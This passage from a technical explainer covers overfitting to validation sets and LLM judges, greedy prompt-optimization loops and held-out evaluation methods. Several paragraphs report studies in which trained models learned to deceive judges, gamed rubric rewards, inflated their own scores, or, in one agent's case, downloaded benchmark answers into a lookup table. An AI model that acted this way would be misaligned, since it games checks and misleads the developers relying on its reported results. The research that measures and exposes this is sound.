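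Another agent then summarized the strategy behind each of these models in at most 32 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A fresh agent received this summary and the training data, but no validation data and none of the explorer's code. Its models came within 5% of the explorer's validation result, or beat it, in 38 of 41 cases. Two of the failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Without a summary, the fresh agent did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the summary contained useful information. One language-modeling strategy still worked when summarized in 16 tokens but failed at 8, when the summary omitted details such as the batch size.

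A strategy that fits in 32 tokens can't contain much detail about thousands of validation items. But with a 5% margin, a model with 94% accuracy would count as reproduced at 89.3%, so this test could miss an overstatement of a few points. The held-out scores are stronger evidence, and they stayed close to the validation scores on all eight tasks.

In a second experiment, the explorers learned only whether each model had beaten the previous best. This is a stricter form of the Ladder because it never reports a score. On all eight tasks, these explorers matched or slightly exceeded the held-out performance of those that saw full scores. Precise scores seem to have added little, probably because the useful changes made large differences.

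### A bound from short descriptions

Bertran and colleagues turned one-bit feedback into a guarantee by counting the possible records again. Let M be the number of descriptions that could have determined the final model, fixed before anyone saw the validation data. With probability at least 1 − δ, the validation score is within

√(ln(2M/δ) / (2n))

of the long-run average. This is the formula for K fixed candidates with M in place of K.

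Suppose the agent can test at most T models and must stop after a set number of improvements. The first model always counts as an improvement because there is no earlier model to beat. By the j-th improvement, the agent has learned only which of the remaining T − 1 tests produced the other j − 1 improvements. The number of possible records is therefore the number of ways to choose j − 1 tests from T − 1.

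Bertran and colleagues allowed 50 models and 7 improvements, which gives about 14 million possible records for the seventh. With 5,000 validation items and 95% confidence across all seven, the limit is 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 points for the seventh. The limit would be 2.8 points for 50 models fixed in advance, so adapting to the feedback less than doubles it. A tighter calculation for right-or-wrong answers reduced the limits to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, where the measured gaps between validation and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

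With 200 prompts, the basic limit for the seventh improvement would be about 23 points. The bound for 32-token summaries is also loose, because it treats every string of tokens as equally likely. With a 50,000-token vocabulary, it allows an error of about 19 points on 5,000 items. The bound also applies only to the reproduced model, not directly to the explorer's own.

To check that their test could detect overfitting, Bertran and colleagues gave explorers the validation data itself and told them to maximize the validation score by any means. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set or added wrong labels. The validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out result in 38 of 102 cases. Fresh agents given 128-token summaries could not reproduce any of those 38 results, and also failed in 6 of the other 64 cases.

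The agents in this experiment trained on the validation data, which is a much cruder way to overfit than learning from a long series of scores. The result confirms that the test catches gross overfitting, but it doesn't show how much an equally determined agent could overfit using scores alone. The guarantee also fails if the language model behind the agent had already seen the validation data during training. Bertran and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain their results, but they could not rule it out.

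### Overfitting to the items and overfitting to the judge

All these bounds compare a score with the average the same evaluator would give over all future items. If the evaluator is a biased judge, that average is biased too. Thresholdout, the Ladder and one-bit feedback can stop a developer from fitting a model to 200 particular prompts, but all three would still reward a style that the judge overrates on every prompt.

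A developer can separate the two problems by measuring the winner's gain over a fixed baseline, such as the model before fine-tuning, in three ways:

| Prompts | Evaluator | Example gain |
|---|---|---|
| Selection set | The judge used for choosing | 6 points |
| Fresh prompts | The same judge | 4 points |
| The same fresh prompts | Human raters or an independent judge | 1 point |

The drop from 6 points to 4 comes from the items and includes the luck in the winner's score, while the drop from 4 to 1 comes from the judge. Both evaluators should grade the same responses, so that a difference in prompt difficulty can't explain the gap between their scores.

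With 200 fresh prompts, each of these gains has a standard error of about 3 points, so the example would need thousands of prompts to be convincing. Evaluators may also use the scale differently. The pass-or-fail judge described earlier would report a real gain of 10 points as only 6. A more accurate evaluator would report a larger gain than the judge, which could hide some overfitting to the judge.

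In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) showed that models can overfit to a judge in a way that new prompts scored by the same judge don't reveal. They fine-tuned small judges to imitate a larger one, gpt-oss-120b, which they treated as the gold standard. They then trained language models with rewards from the small judges and tested them on 1,000 held-out prompts. When the small judges scored without reasoning first, they eventually gave most of the trained models the maximum score of 9, while the gold-standard judge's scores for the same models fell. Larger judges delayed the decline but didn't prevent it, and neither did a KL penalty.

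### Choosing a checkpoint with a weak judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, show how this affects the choice of checkpoint. They trained models to answer medical and science questions. An LLM judge checked each answer against a rubric (a list of criteria), and the reward was the weighted share of criteria met. On test questions, the researchers compared this judge with a panel of three stronger models from different companies, which used the same rubrics.

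With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the reward kept rising while the panel's scores improved much less and then leveled off. Every 25 training steps, Mahmoud and colleagues examined the criteria that the judge had newly begun to credit. The share that all three panel members rejected rose during training from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. The judge often gave credit for meeting half of a two-part criterion, or for a claim that the answer only implied.

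The weak judge's scores were highest at or near the end of every run, so a developer who chose checkpoints by them would have kept one of the last. On HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the share of rejected credits in medicine stayed between 15% and 21%, and the HealthBench score rose until the end of training.

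Mahmoud and colleagues also found a warning sign that doesn't require a second judge. They measured how much a model's predictions changed when they showed it the rubric. This difference stopped shrinking, or began to grow, at about the time the panel's scores stopped improving. In all four runs, the checkpoint selected by this measure was within 100 training steps of the one the panel scored highest.

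### How different the second evaluator must be

Because Mahmoud and colleagues' panel used the same rubrics as the training judge, it couldn't detect what the rubrics left out. On 78.4% of prompts, judges that saw no rubric preferred the original model even to the one trained with the stronger judge, according to the review *Checking the Checkers* (2026). The trained model's answers were more complete, but less accurate, less concise and less relevant.

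Liu and colleagues found a more serious failure when their small judges reasoned before scoring. The models trained with these judges also earned high scores from the gold-standard judge, and one did very well on a separate benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge. When the researchers read more than 100 of that model's answers, they found that it had learned to deceive the judges instead of doing what users asked. Neither the gold-standard judge nor GPT-4.1 was a fully independent check, because the small judges had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning and GPT-4.1 comes from the same company as that judge.

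Developers can also overfit a judge to human labels. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) reports that repeatedly revising a judge's instructions to match ten human-labeled cases improved its agreement on those cases but not on human judgment in general. Checking such a judge requires fresh human labels.

Switching judges can also change which model wins, even when no model was trained against a judge. In *ProactBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 ranked first when GPT-5.4 was the judge, but judges from two other companies graded the same responses and both ranked Qwen3.5-397B first. The comparison used only 50 dialogues, so it is weak evidence about which model is better, but a developer choosing between the two would have picked a different one depending on the judge.

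For automatically tuned prompts, *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) recommends using a judge from one model family during tuning and judges from other families for the final check. It may also matter whether the tuning judge is lenient or strict. In *Exploiting LLM-as-a-Judge Disposition on Free Text Legal QA via Prompt Optimization* (2026), prompts tuned under a lenient judge kept more of their gains under a strict judge than prompts tuned under a strict judge kept under a lenient one.

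### Gains that survived a change of judge

Many gains remain when a different model judges the answers. *User as Code* (2026) compares seven systems that help AI agents remember facts about users. A Claude model regraded all 7,700 answers that a Gemini model had graded, and the main rankings stayed the same. The judges agreed on almost every answer in one of the two benchmarks, where the questions were about stored facts and left less room for style to influence the grade.

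In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a tuned prompt raised the score on 12 held-out tasks by 0.069 under a judge from the same family as the tuning judge, and by 0.129 under a judge from another family. With so few tasks, the difference between the two gains may be noise, but the improvement clearly didn't depend on the tuning judge.

*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares LLM judges with human raters. By majority vote, four LLM judges preferred the trained model's answer on 63.3% of prompts and the original model's on 13.3%. The human majority preferred the trained model's answer on 50.7% and the original's on 8.7%, and called the rest ties. The trained model's lead was therefore 50 points with the judges and 42 with the human raters. The test was small and the raters were not experts, but they saw most of the improvement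 that the judges saw.

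## Automated loops that keep each change that scores better

Developers can automate the whole cycle of adaptive reuse. A language model proposes changes to a system, such as a reworded instruction, a different training setting or an edit to its code. A program then scores each changed version on a small set of items. If the best one scores higher than the current version, called the incumbent, it becomes the incumbent for the next round. Researchers call this rule greedy acceptance. *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift* (2026) describes Karpathy's "autoresearch" loop in these terms. It adds that loops built around a single score are known to raise it without improving the system, for example by changing the random seed or narrowing the validation data.

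Within one round, the optimizer's curse works as it does for checkpoints. But each round also determines whether to replace the current version, which was selected earlier partly because noise raised its score.

### Accepted steps that lead downhill

The noise in a comparison between two versions depends on how many items they score differently on. If two equally good versions differ on 20% of items, the difference between their scores has a standard deviation of about 11 points with 16 items and 2.8 points with 256.

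Suppose a model proposes one change per round and every change makes the system 1 point worse. The loop tests each change on fresh items, and the noise in each comparison has a standard deviation of 3 points. The loop keeps a change when the noise favors it by more than 1 point, which happens in 37% of rounds. The kept changes appear to improve the system by about 2.1 points on average. Over 20 rounds, the loop keeps about seven changes, and their measured gains add up to about 15 points, while true accuracy falls by about 7 points.

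Hu and Tang prove more generally that if all proposals are equally harmful and each round uses fresh items, accuracy falls each round by an average of the harm of one change multiplied by the chance of accepting one. That chance falls with more items and rises with more candidates, and in the example it could be as high as 84% with four candidates per round.

This is consistent with the earlier result that the top scorer is on average at least as good as a random candidate. In this example, the best option is to keep the incumbent, and greedy acceptance doesn't account for the fact that most changes do harm. Accounting for it means requiring a larger lead before accepting a change. If changes are 1 point worse on average, their real effects have a standard deviation of 2 points and the noise has a standard deviation of 3 points, a candidate should lead by at least 2.25 points.

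### A lucky incumbent

Most loops reuse the same items in every round. Suppose the incumbent has a true accuracy of 75% but scored 80% on the selection set. A candidate with a true accuracy of 77% and average luck scores 77%, so the loop rejects a real improvement. Because of the incumbent's luck, every later candidate has to score 5 points higher to be accepted.

Hu and Tang call this possible effect lock-in. It also blocks harmful changes, so a loop that reuses its items may lose less accuracy than one that draws new items each time. Lock-in is weaker if candidates share the incumbent's luck. A lightly edited instruction will probably get many of the same items right, including those the incumbent got right by chance.

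In one small comparison, loops with fresh items accepted 33 changes over three runs, while loops that reused their items accepted 16. A larger share of the changes accepted with fresh items was harmful (39% against 25%), and the final gain on held-out items was smaller (14.4 points against 21.3). This fits the theory, but there were only three runs, the difference in harmful changes could be chance, and the runs with fresh items produced fewer usable candidates per round.

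### When models rewrote their own instructions

Hu and Tang studied complete loops in which Qwen language models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions. Each run began with a one-sentence instruction, such as "Classify the question." In each of 20 rounds, the model received the current instruction and four of its mistakes, then wrote four new versions. The loop scored them on 16, 64 or 256 items.

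The three tasks were sorting questions into 50 types by the answer they call for (TREC), sorting bank customers' messages into 77 categories (Banking77), and solving grade-school math problems (GSM8K). Hu and Tang measured real progress on 600 held-out items per task. They wrote down their hypotheses before the runs and used eight seeds for each condition. The mistakes shown to the model came from separate items, so the size of the selection set affected only the scoring.

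The table gives the results for greedy acceptance, in percentage points. The overstatement uses held-out accuracy as the measure of true quality:

| Task and model size | Held-out gain, 16 items | Held-out gain, 256 items | Overstatement, 16 items | Overstatement, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion | 13.7 | 24.2 | 17.3 | 1.4 |
| TREC, 7 billion | 14.0 | 20.4 | 16.6 | 1.3 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | −0.5 | 13.2 | 2.7 |
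| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | 1.5 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 4.9 |

The final score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 items and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. This reduction was statistically significant in every row except Banking77, where it narrowly missed significance. With 16 items, the selection score on Banking77 rose by 12.5 points, but held-out accuracy did not improve.

Larger selection sets led to better instructions on TREC but made no clear difference on GSM8K, where no version of the loop gained more than 3.1 points. More precise scores can't help much if the model rarely generates a better instruction. They also require more evaluations per candidate, 16 times as many with 256 items as with 16.

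In a separate set of runs, Hu and Tang scored every candidate on held-out items. On TREC, between 75% and 100% of the first round's rewrites beat the one-sentence instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of rewrites improved on the incumbent, depending on the setting, and the average rewrite lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 13.5 points. Under these conditions, greedy acceptance with fresh items would gradually reduce accuracy.

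The main runs reused their items, and most didn't lose accuracy. Their results are consistent with lock-in. With 16 items, the incumbent's score overstated its accuracy by more than the starting instruction's score did. The difference averaged 7.6 points in the first three rounds and 13.6 points in the second half of the run. When a change replaced an incumbent that had itself been selected, the measured gain was too high by 5.2 points on average, compared with the 9.7 points implied by the model for fresh items.

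It's less clear whether lock-in made the loops miss real improvements. In the later rounds of the runs that scored every candidate on held-out items, only 1.7% of candidates beat the incumbent on the selection set, while 16% beat it on the held-out items. But only 2.3% of candidates led on the held-out items by more than 1.8 points, which is about the error of that measurement.

### Stricter rules for accepting a change

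If greedy acceptance lets lucky changes through, a loop could ask for stronger evidence. Hu and Tang tried three ways of doing this:

- McNemar's test counts the items that the candidate gets right and the incumbent gets wrong (wins), and the reverse (losses). The loop accepts the candidate only if chance would rarely produce so many more wins than losses.
- Select-then-confirm picks the best candidate on half of the items and accepts it only if it also beats the incumbent on the other half.
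- A calibrated rule uses earlier pilot runs to estimate how often rewrites help, and sets the required lead accordingly.

The table gives the average held-out gain over a whole run with 16 selection items, in percentage points:

| Rule | TREC, 1.5 billion | TREC, 7 billion | Banking77 | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 13.7 | 14.0 | −0.6 | 1.5 |
| McNemar's test | 6.3 | 1.8 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Select-then-confirm | 15.8 | 7.6 | −2.3 | 1.1 |
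| Calibrated rule | 12.4 | 11.5 | 0.5 | −4.3 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. The calibrated rule finished 2.1 points behind it on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points behind to 0.1 ahead, and select-then-confirm finished 1.6 points behind. McNemar's test accepted only three changes in 32 runs, so it avoided harm on Banking77 but missed most of the available gain on TREC.

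The same rules looked better when Hu and Tang tested single decisions on fresh items. With 16 items, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the calibrated rule did 0.77 points better than greedy. That advantage did not carry over to complete runs. Lock-in may explain this, because it already makes greedy acceptance more cautious, but the experiments don't isolate its effect.

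### PACE and the case for testing each change

In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) reached a more favorable conclusion about strict acceptance. PACE treats each comparison as a series of bets. It starts with a wealth of 1 and stakes half of its current wealth on each item where the candidate and the incumbent receive different grades. A win for the candidate multiplies the wealth by 1.5, and a loss halves it. PACE accepts the candidate as soon as the wealth reaches 20, and rejects it if the items run out first.

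If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, wins are at most as likely as losses, so the wealth doesn't grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the wealth ever reaches 20 is then at most 1 in 20, even though PACE checks after every item and can stop at any time. But this limit applies to each candidate separately, so a loop that tested 100 useless changes could still accept up to five of them on average.

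In one experiment, ZayxShawn gave small Qwen models a deliberately harmful instruction that the proposing model could remove. Greedy acceptance kept about three changes per run, and 30% to 42% of them failed to improve accuracy on 120 fresh questions. PACE accepted only the one real improvement. Both methods raised accuracy by 57 points with the 1.5-billion-parameter model. With the 3-billion-parameter model, PACE raised it by 74 points and greedy acceptance by 54, but the greedy results varied so much over five seeds that the difference could be due to chance.

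In another experiment, there was no large improvement to find and the models' answers varied randomly. Greedy acceptance kept 13 to 21 changes per run, while PACE kept fewer than one. Between 72% and 100% of the changes that greedy acceptance kept did not improve accuracy. It lowered the smallest model's accuracy by 4.9 points. The largest model's accuracy did not fall, but none of the changes kept for it improved accuracy either.

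ZayxShawn disagrees with Hu and Tang on two points, the first being whether a strict test preserves real gains. PACE preserved a gain that was enormous, but most useful changes are smaller. If a change fixes 60% of items and breaks 3%, PACE needs about 14 items to accept it. If it fixes 15% and breaks 5%, PACE needs about 115. With 16 items, PACE can accept a change only once it has fixed at least eight more items than it has broken.

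ZayxShawn saw the same drawback in a milder version of the first experiment, where PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. Hu and Tang also tried a variant of the betting test in exploratory runs with 16 items and three seeds. The variant accepted no changes, so it missed greedy acceptance's 15.8-point gain on TREC but also avoided greedy's 5.4-point loss on Banking77. Hu and Tang tested the published PACE rule only on single decisions, so their main study doesn't show how it performs over whole runs.

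The two also disagree on how much damage greedy acceptance does when no improvement is available. Hu and Tang's exploratory runs lost accuracy on Banking77, but their pre-registered runs ended only 0.6 points below where they started, a drop that could be due to chance. ZayxShawn found the clearest damage in a model with half a billion parameters, smaller than any that Hu and Tang used, so both results may be right.

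PACE's guarantee is also weaker in a loop like Hu and Tang's, which picks the best of four candidates before testing it. Even with fresh items, the chance of accepting a useless change could rise from 5% to as much as 20%. If the loop reuses items, even the 20% limit isn't guaranteed, and ZayxShawn accepts that the theorem doesn't cover the adaptive loop as a whole.

A later study, *SAGE* (Wang, Xia and colleagues, 2026), supports strict acceptance in a different setting. It tested loops that edit an agent's skill document, which describes the agent's workflow and how it should use its tools. The acceptance rule is a version of McNemar's test that can weight losses more heavily than wins, and it also limits the share of solved items that a change may break. It gave a higher final score than greedy acceptance in all 20 combinations of five benchmarks and four models. On LiveMath, a mathematics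 benchmark, the score rose from 34.2% to 48.8%.

Wang and colleagues also report that accepted changes broke fewer solved items in 19 of the 20 combinations, and often broke none. This is weaker evidence, because a rule that rejected every change would break nothing. The final scores are harder to reconcile with Hu and Tang's results. Part of the difference may be that Wang and colleagues tuned the strictness of their rule on held-out data, while the McNemar test in Hu and Tang's main study used a fixed standard.

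### Better starting points and published optimizers

Because a one-sentence instruction leaves plenty of room for improvement, Hu and Tang repeated the experiment with a newer model, Qwen3.5-4B, starting from an instruction that one of its earlier runs had already improved. On TREC, only 5% of the new rewrites beat that instruction.

They also examined two published programs for improving instructions. GEPA keeps a pool of instructions, revises them in response to mistakes and returns the one with the highest validation score. MIPROv2 proposes a fixed set of instructions at the start and searches among them. The runs of both programs began with a one-sentence instruction. In the table, the reported gain is measured on the items used to make the choice, and the real gain is measured on the 600 held-out items.

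| System and task | Reported gain, 16 items | Real gain, 16 items | Reported gain, 256 items | Real gain, 256 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy loop, good start, TREC | 14.8 | −1.5 | 6.0 | 4.6 |
| Greedy loop, good start, Banking77 | 11.7 | 0.2 | 3.6 | 2.0 |
| GEPA, TREC | 45.0 | 18.5 | 17.0 | 19.0 |
| GEPA, Banking77 | 22.5 | 3.7 | 4.5 | 0.8 |
| MIPROv2, TREC | 11.2 | 5.8 | 12.1 | 11.4 |
| MIPROv2, Banking77 | 5.0 | −1.6 | 2.5 | 0.1 |

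With 16 items, every system's reported gain was far larger than its actual gain. These figures show that the validation scores GEPA uses to choose an instruction are a poor measure of how much that instruction has improved. GEPA's published results come from separate test sets, so the figures don't discredit them.

For GEPA, the larger validation set made the reported score more accurate but did not produce a clearly better instruction. With the same budget, GEPA built a pool of 91 instructions when it used 16 validation items, but only 9 when it used 256. MIPROv2 chose from almost the same proposals in both cases, and on TREC the larger set roughly doubled its real gain. Whether more precise scores are worthwhile therefore depends on how much searching the developer has to give up to get them.

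### Checking the final result on 64 new items

A developer can correct the reported result without altering how the loop chooses changes. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and the nearly final one on 64 audit items not used for selection. This took 128 extra evaluations, a tenth of the number that a loop with 16 selection items uses to score candidates.

Across 151 runs with 16 selection items, the loops overstated their gains by 10.8 points on average, and the typical (root-mean-square) error was 15.5 points. The audit removed the average overstatement and cut the typical error to 5.7 points. Shrinking the reported gains also removed most of the average error, but left errors of up to 8.5 points in individual settings.

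An error of 5.7 points is still large, because the average real gain in these runs was only 6.2 points. With 128 audit items, the error fell to 4.4 points. Hu and Tang estimate that detecting a gain of a few points would take a few hundred items. An audit of 64 items can reveal the problem when a loop has a reported gain of 40 points but a real gain of 20, but it can't reliably show whether a gain of 3 points is real.

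The evidence covers short instructions and tasks with fixed scoring rules, and the largest model that proposed changes had 27 billion parameters. It does not cover agents or code, where results may vary more from run to run. That extra variation would make the overstatement larger if the real effects of changes stayed the same.

### Research agents on Kaggle competitions

Agents that write training code can run the same kind of loop for days. Hambardzumyan and colleagues cite earlier experiments on MLE-bench, a benchmark of Kaggle competitions in which agents can win simulated medals. In those experiments, choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score would have raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points.

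That is an upper limit on what better selection could achieve. The same test scores were used to pick the submission and to decide whether it won a medal, so part of the increase comes from the optimizer's curse.

Hambardzumyan and colleagues attribute the gap partly to agents that inflated their own scores, and partly to using the same validation data for the search and the final choice. Their system, AIRA2, replaces the agents' own scoring with the fixed split and hidden answers described earlier. Agents trained their models on 80% of the labeled data, scores on another 10% guided the search, and scores on the last 10% determined which model to submit.

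The change stopped the decline in longer runs and raised the share of runs that won a medal after 72 hours from 47.5% to 61.1%. Choosing by test score would still have placed the agents about 4 percentile points higher, but this gap is far smaller than the improvement from the new scoring. The agents improved even though they had a fifth less training data.

AIRA2 kept the data split constant, hid the answers and took scoring away from the agents at the same time, so the comparison doesn't show which of these changes mattered most.

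Hidden answers also don't help if an agent can find them elsewhere. On another benchmark, AIRA2 beat the best published result on 11 of 20 tasks. When Hambardzumyan and colleagues read the code, they found possible unfair advantages in five of the 11. For a set of questions about financial reports, the agent had got a perfect score by downloading the answers from a public repository and building a lookup table. More test questions from the same source would not have revealed the problem.

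Larger validation sets may explain why some research agents overfit much less than the loops that rewrote instructions. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation items for most tasks, and their agents' validation scores stayed close to their held-out scores. The random error in a score is about 18 times smaller with 5,000 items than with 16.

How well a loop works also depends on how many of the possible changes help, because a small lead is more likely to be real when many do. *FML-bench* (2026) compares six agents on 18 machine learning research tasks and reports that a simple greedy agent did nearly as well as the best one, which searched a branching tree of possible changes. Greedy search tended to work better on tasks with many opportunities for improvement.

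Other research agents try to separate lucky training runs from real improvements. The agent in *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) first measures how much results vary between random seeds, then retests its best result on new seeds before counting it as an improvement. *AutoScientists* (2026) calls it "champion pollution" when a lucky run becomes the incumbent. Its program accepts a new version that leads by more than two standard deviations of the variation between runs. If the lead is smaller, it reruns the new version with another seed and accepts it only if both runs beat the incumbent.

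Requiring a lead of two standard deviations is less strict than it sounds, because the incumbent's score is also noisy. If a change has no effect and each version has run once, the new version will lead by that much about 8% of the time. The rule also reruns only the new version, so an incumbent that scored high by luck keeps that score. Rerunning the incumbent would make it easier for good changes to pass, but Hu and Tang's small comparison suggests that more harmful changes might pass too.

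## Separating the data that selects from the data that reports

Developers can avoid publishing an inflated score by splitting their prompts into a selection set and a held-out set before scoring anything. They choose a checkpoint using the selection set, then score only that checkpoint on the held-out set. The 64-item audit that Hu and Tang added to their loops used this kind of split.

### What a split corrects and what it costs

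The winner's score on the held-out set is still q + b + e. But luck on the selection prompts doesn't carry over to different prompts, so the noise e averages zero, as it would for any other checkpoint. The expected score is q + b, the pass rate the same evaluator would give over unlimited prompts. If the evaluator is unbiased, this equals the winner's true quality.

Splitting the data doesn't improve the choice, because the developer picks the winner before seeing the held-out score. A checkpoint that won by luck is still the one users get. The choice usually gets worse, because the split leaves less data for selection.

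In the example with 20 checkpoints and 200 prompts, putting half of the prompts in each set raises the noise in a selection score from about 3.1 points to 4.3. If the true pass rates have a standard deviation of 1 point and the noise is independent, the winner's expected real lead over the average checkpoint falls from

1.87 / √(1 + 3.06²) ≈ 0.58 points

to

1.87 / √(1 + 4.33²) ≈ 0.42 points

The honest score therefore costs about 0.16 points of quality. Other splits trade one goal against the other:

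| Prompts for choosing | Prompts for reporting | Winner's real lead | Noise in the held-out score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 0 | 0.58 points | no held-out score |
| 150 | 50 | 0.51 points | 6.1 points |
| 100 | 100 | 0.42 points | 4.3 points |
| 50 | 150 | 0.30 points | 3.5 points |

With an even split of the 200 prompts, the winner scores about 83% on the selection half and 75.4% on average on the other half. A single held-out score is still typically off by 4.3 points, not much better than the error of a little under 6 points from using all 200 prompts for both selection and reporting. But the held-out score is now as likely to be too low as too high.

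Splitting the data hurts selection mainly when prompts are scarce. A limit on grading matters less, because only the winner needs held-out scores. Suppose a developer has plenty of prompts but can collect only 4,000 grades. Scoring 20 checkpoints on 190 prompts each leaves 200 grades for testing the winner on new prompts. The winner's expected real lead is then 0.57 points, almost the same as without a split.

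### Going back after a disappointing score

The held-out score is unbiased only if the developer would publish it whatever its value. Suppose the developer wants at least 78%. Whenever the held-out score falls short, the developer trains 20 new checkpoints, chooses again and tests the new winner on 100 fresh prompts. If every winner has a true pass rate of 75.4%, about 27% of these tests will score above 78%. The developer needs three or four attempts on average, and the published score averages 80.7%, close to the 80.9% it would have averaged with no split.

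Fresh prompts don't prevent this, because the developer still uses the held-out score to decide when to stop, which makes it a selection score. Using the same 100 prompts every time would add the problem of adaptive reuse, which Thresholdout and the Ladder are meant to limit. A developer who has gone back can still get an unbiased score by testing the accepted checkpoint once more on new prompts and publishing that result, even if it is lower.

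### Nested cross-validation

A developer with few prompts, say 200, can use each one for both selection and reporting. The developer splits the prompts in half, chooses a checkpoint on the first half and scores it on the second, then swaps the halves and repeats. The developer reports the average of the two held-out scores and releases the checkpoint that scores highest on all 200 prompts.

The two halves may pick different checkpoints, and the developer may release neither. The average therefore estimates the expected pass rate of a checkpoint chosen with 100 prompts, which is 75.4% here. The developer chose the released checkpoint with all 200 prompts, so its expected pass rate is slightly higher, at 75.6%.

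Nested cross-validation applies the same idea to the whole process of building a model. Ordinary cross-validation divides the data into parts called folds, trains on all but one, tests on the one left out, repeats this for every fold and averages the results. Developers often use it to search for the best hyperparameters, but the lowest error found in the search is too optimistic an estimate of the error on new data. The nested version puts the search inside a second loop. For each outer fold, the developer holds out the fold, repeats the entire search on the remaining data, trains a model with the chosen setting and tests it on the held-out fold.

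Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, showed how large the bias can be when data are scarce. They generated datasets of 40 samples, each with 6,000 random features. The two classes did not differ, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. After tuning, the lowest cross-validation error averaged 37.8% for one type of classifier and 41.7% for another. For both types, the estimate was more than 20 points too low in over a fifth of the datasets.

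Nesting removed this optimism, raising the estimate for the first type of classifier to 54.2%. On other datasets, where the classes did differ, the nested estimate for the second type was 35.3%, compared with a true error of 32.0%. Varma and Simon attribute these overestimates to training on 39 samples instead of 40. That may explain the second overestimate but not the first, because an extra sample can't help when the classes don't differ. A more likely cause of the first is that leaving out one sample leaves 19 from its class and 20 from the other, which may bias the classifier towards the wrong class.

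Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, compared fully nested cross-validation with a shortcut on 13 benchmark datasets. The shortcut tunes the hyperparameters once on all the data, then cross-validates with those settings fixed. It made the error rate look 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points lower on every dataset. This bias is usually smaller when the dataset is larger and there are few hyperparameters to tune.

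Even small biases can produce a false winner. When Cawley and Talbot repeated the tuning for every training set, three classifiers performed about equally well. But one of them appeared significantly better than the other two when they evaluated it with another popular shortcut, which tunes on only the first five training sets and uses the median settings for the rest. The shortcut also gave overly optimistic results in a simulation with entirely separate data, so reusing test data doesn't fully explain the advantage. The median of five searches is also less noisy than the single search a developer would actually run.

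Nested cross-validation helps less with choosing an algorithm than with estimating its performance. Wainer and Cawley (2018), in *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications*, tested 12 algorithms on 115 datasets. Ordinary cross-validation generally selected algorithms of practically the same quality as nested cross-validation did, provided the algorithms had few hyperparameters to tune.

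Repeating a language model's training for every fold would take a great deal of compute. A developer choosing among finished checkpoints can avoid this because the selection prompts weren't part of the training data. The developer only needs to score every checkpoint once on every prompt, then split the table of scores in many ways and repeat the choice of checkpoint for each split.

### SIREN

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation*, developed a method of this kind called SIREN. They designed it for programs that search for better prompts, but it would also work for a list of checkpoints:

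1. The search finishes, and the developer freezes a shortlist of candidates.
2. The developer scores each candidate on a pool of items that the search did not use, and randomly splits the pool into a scoring part and a held-out part.
3. The scores on the first part determine a weight for each candidate.
4. SIREN averages the candidates' scores on the held-out part, using those weights.
5. It repeats steps 2 to 4 with new random splits, ten in the main experiments, and averages the results.
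6. A bootstrap, which simulates drawing a different pool of items, gives a confidence interval.

If Sₖ is candidate k's score on the scoring part, its weight is

wₖ = exp(Sₖ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ/τ)

The temperature τ controls how strongly the weights favor high scores. At very low temperatures, nearly all the weight goes to the top candidate. Bernau, Augustin and Boulesteix had proposed a similar weighted average for hyperparameter tuning, which they describe as a smooth version of nested cross-validation.

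SIREN uses soft weights so that its bootstrap works. For each item, it calculates how much the estimate would change if that item counted slightly more. An item in the held-out part affects the estimate directly, and one in the scoring part affects it by shifting the weights. SIREN multiplies these effects by random numbers and adds them up, repeats this 2,000 times, and uses the spread of the totals to form the interval. This is much faster than repeating the search. The method would fail if SIREN selected only the top candidate, because a tiny change in one item usually leaves the winner the same but occasionally replaces it, and the calculation misses those jumps.

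Zhang and colleagues confirmed this in simulations with two candidates and 500 items. When one candidate was moderately better than the other, intervals based on a hard choice contained the right value 89.8% of the time instead of 95%. With soft weights, the figure stayed between 93.7% and 96.0%.

In another simulation, all the candidates were equally good. The highest score overstated their quality by 1.5 points with 3 candidates and by 4.0 points with 50, while SIREN's average error was at most 0.3 points. The candidates shared some of their noise. If the noise had been independent, the overstatement with 50 candidates would have been about 4.9 points. When one developer reported the best of 50 candidates and another the best of 3, the first appeared to have the better system 94% of the time.

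### Tuned prompts on MMLU-Pro

Zhang and colleagues then tested SIREN on the mathematics and law questions of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark. Two search programs, random search and MIPROv2, tuned prompts for 11 open-weight models at four budgets, for a total of 176 cases. The searches used 100 questions and kept 6 to 10 candidates. SIREN and several simpler methods then used more than 1,000 other questions to estimate whether the tuned system beat the default prompt.

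The table shows how often each method gave the right answer. In the first column, the reference for the tuned system is the average result of SIREN's soft weights over a very large number of splits. In the second, each method has its own reference, based on how it selects candidates:

| Method | Correct by SIREN's reference | Correct by the method's own reference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score on all questions | 109 of 176 | 165 of 176 |
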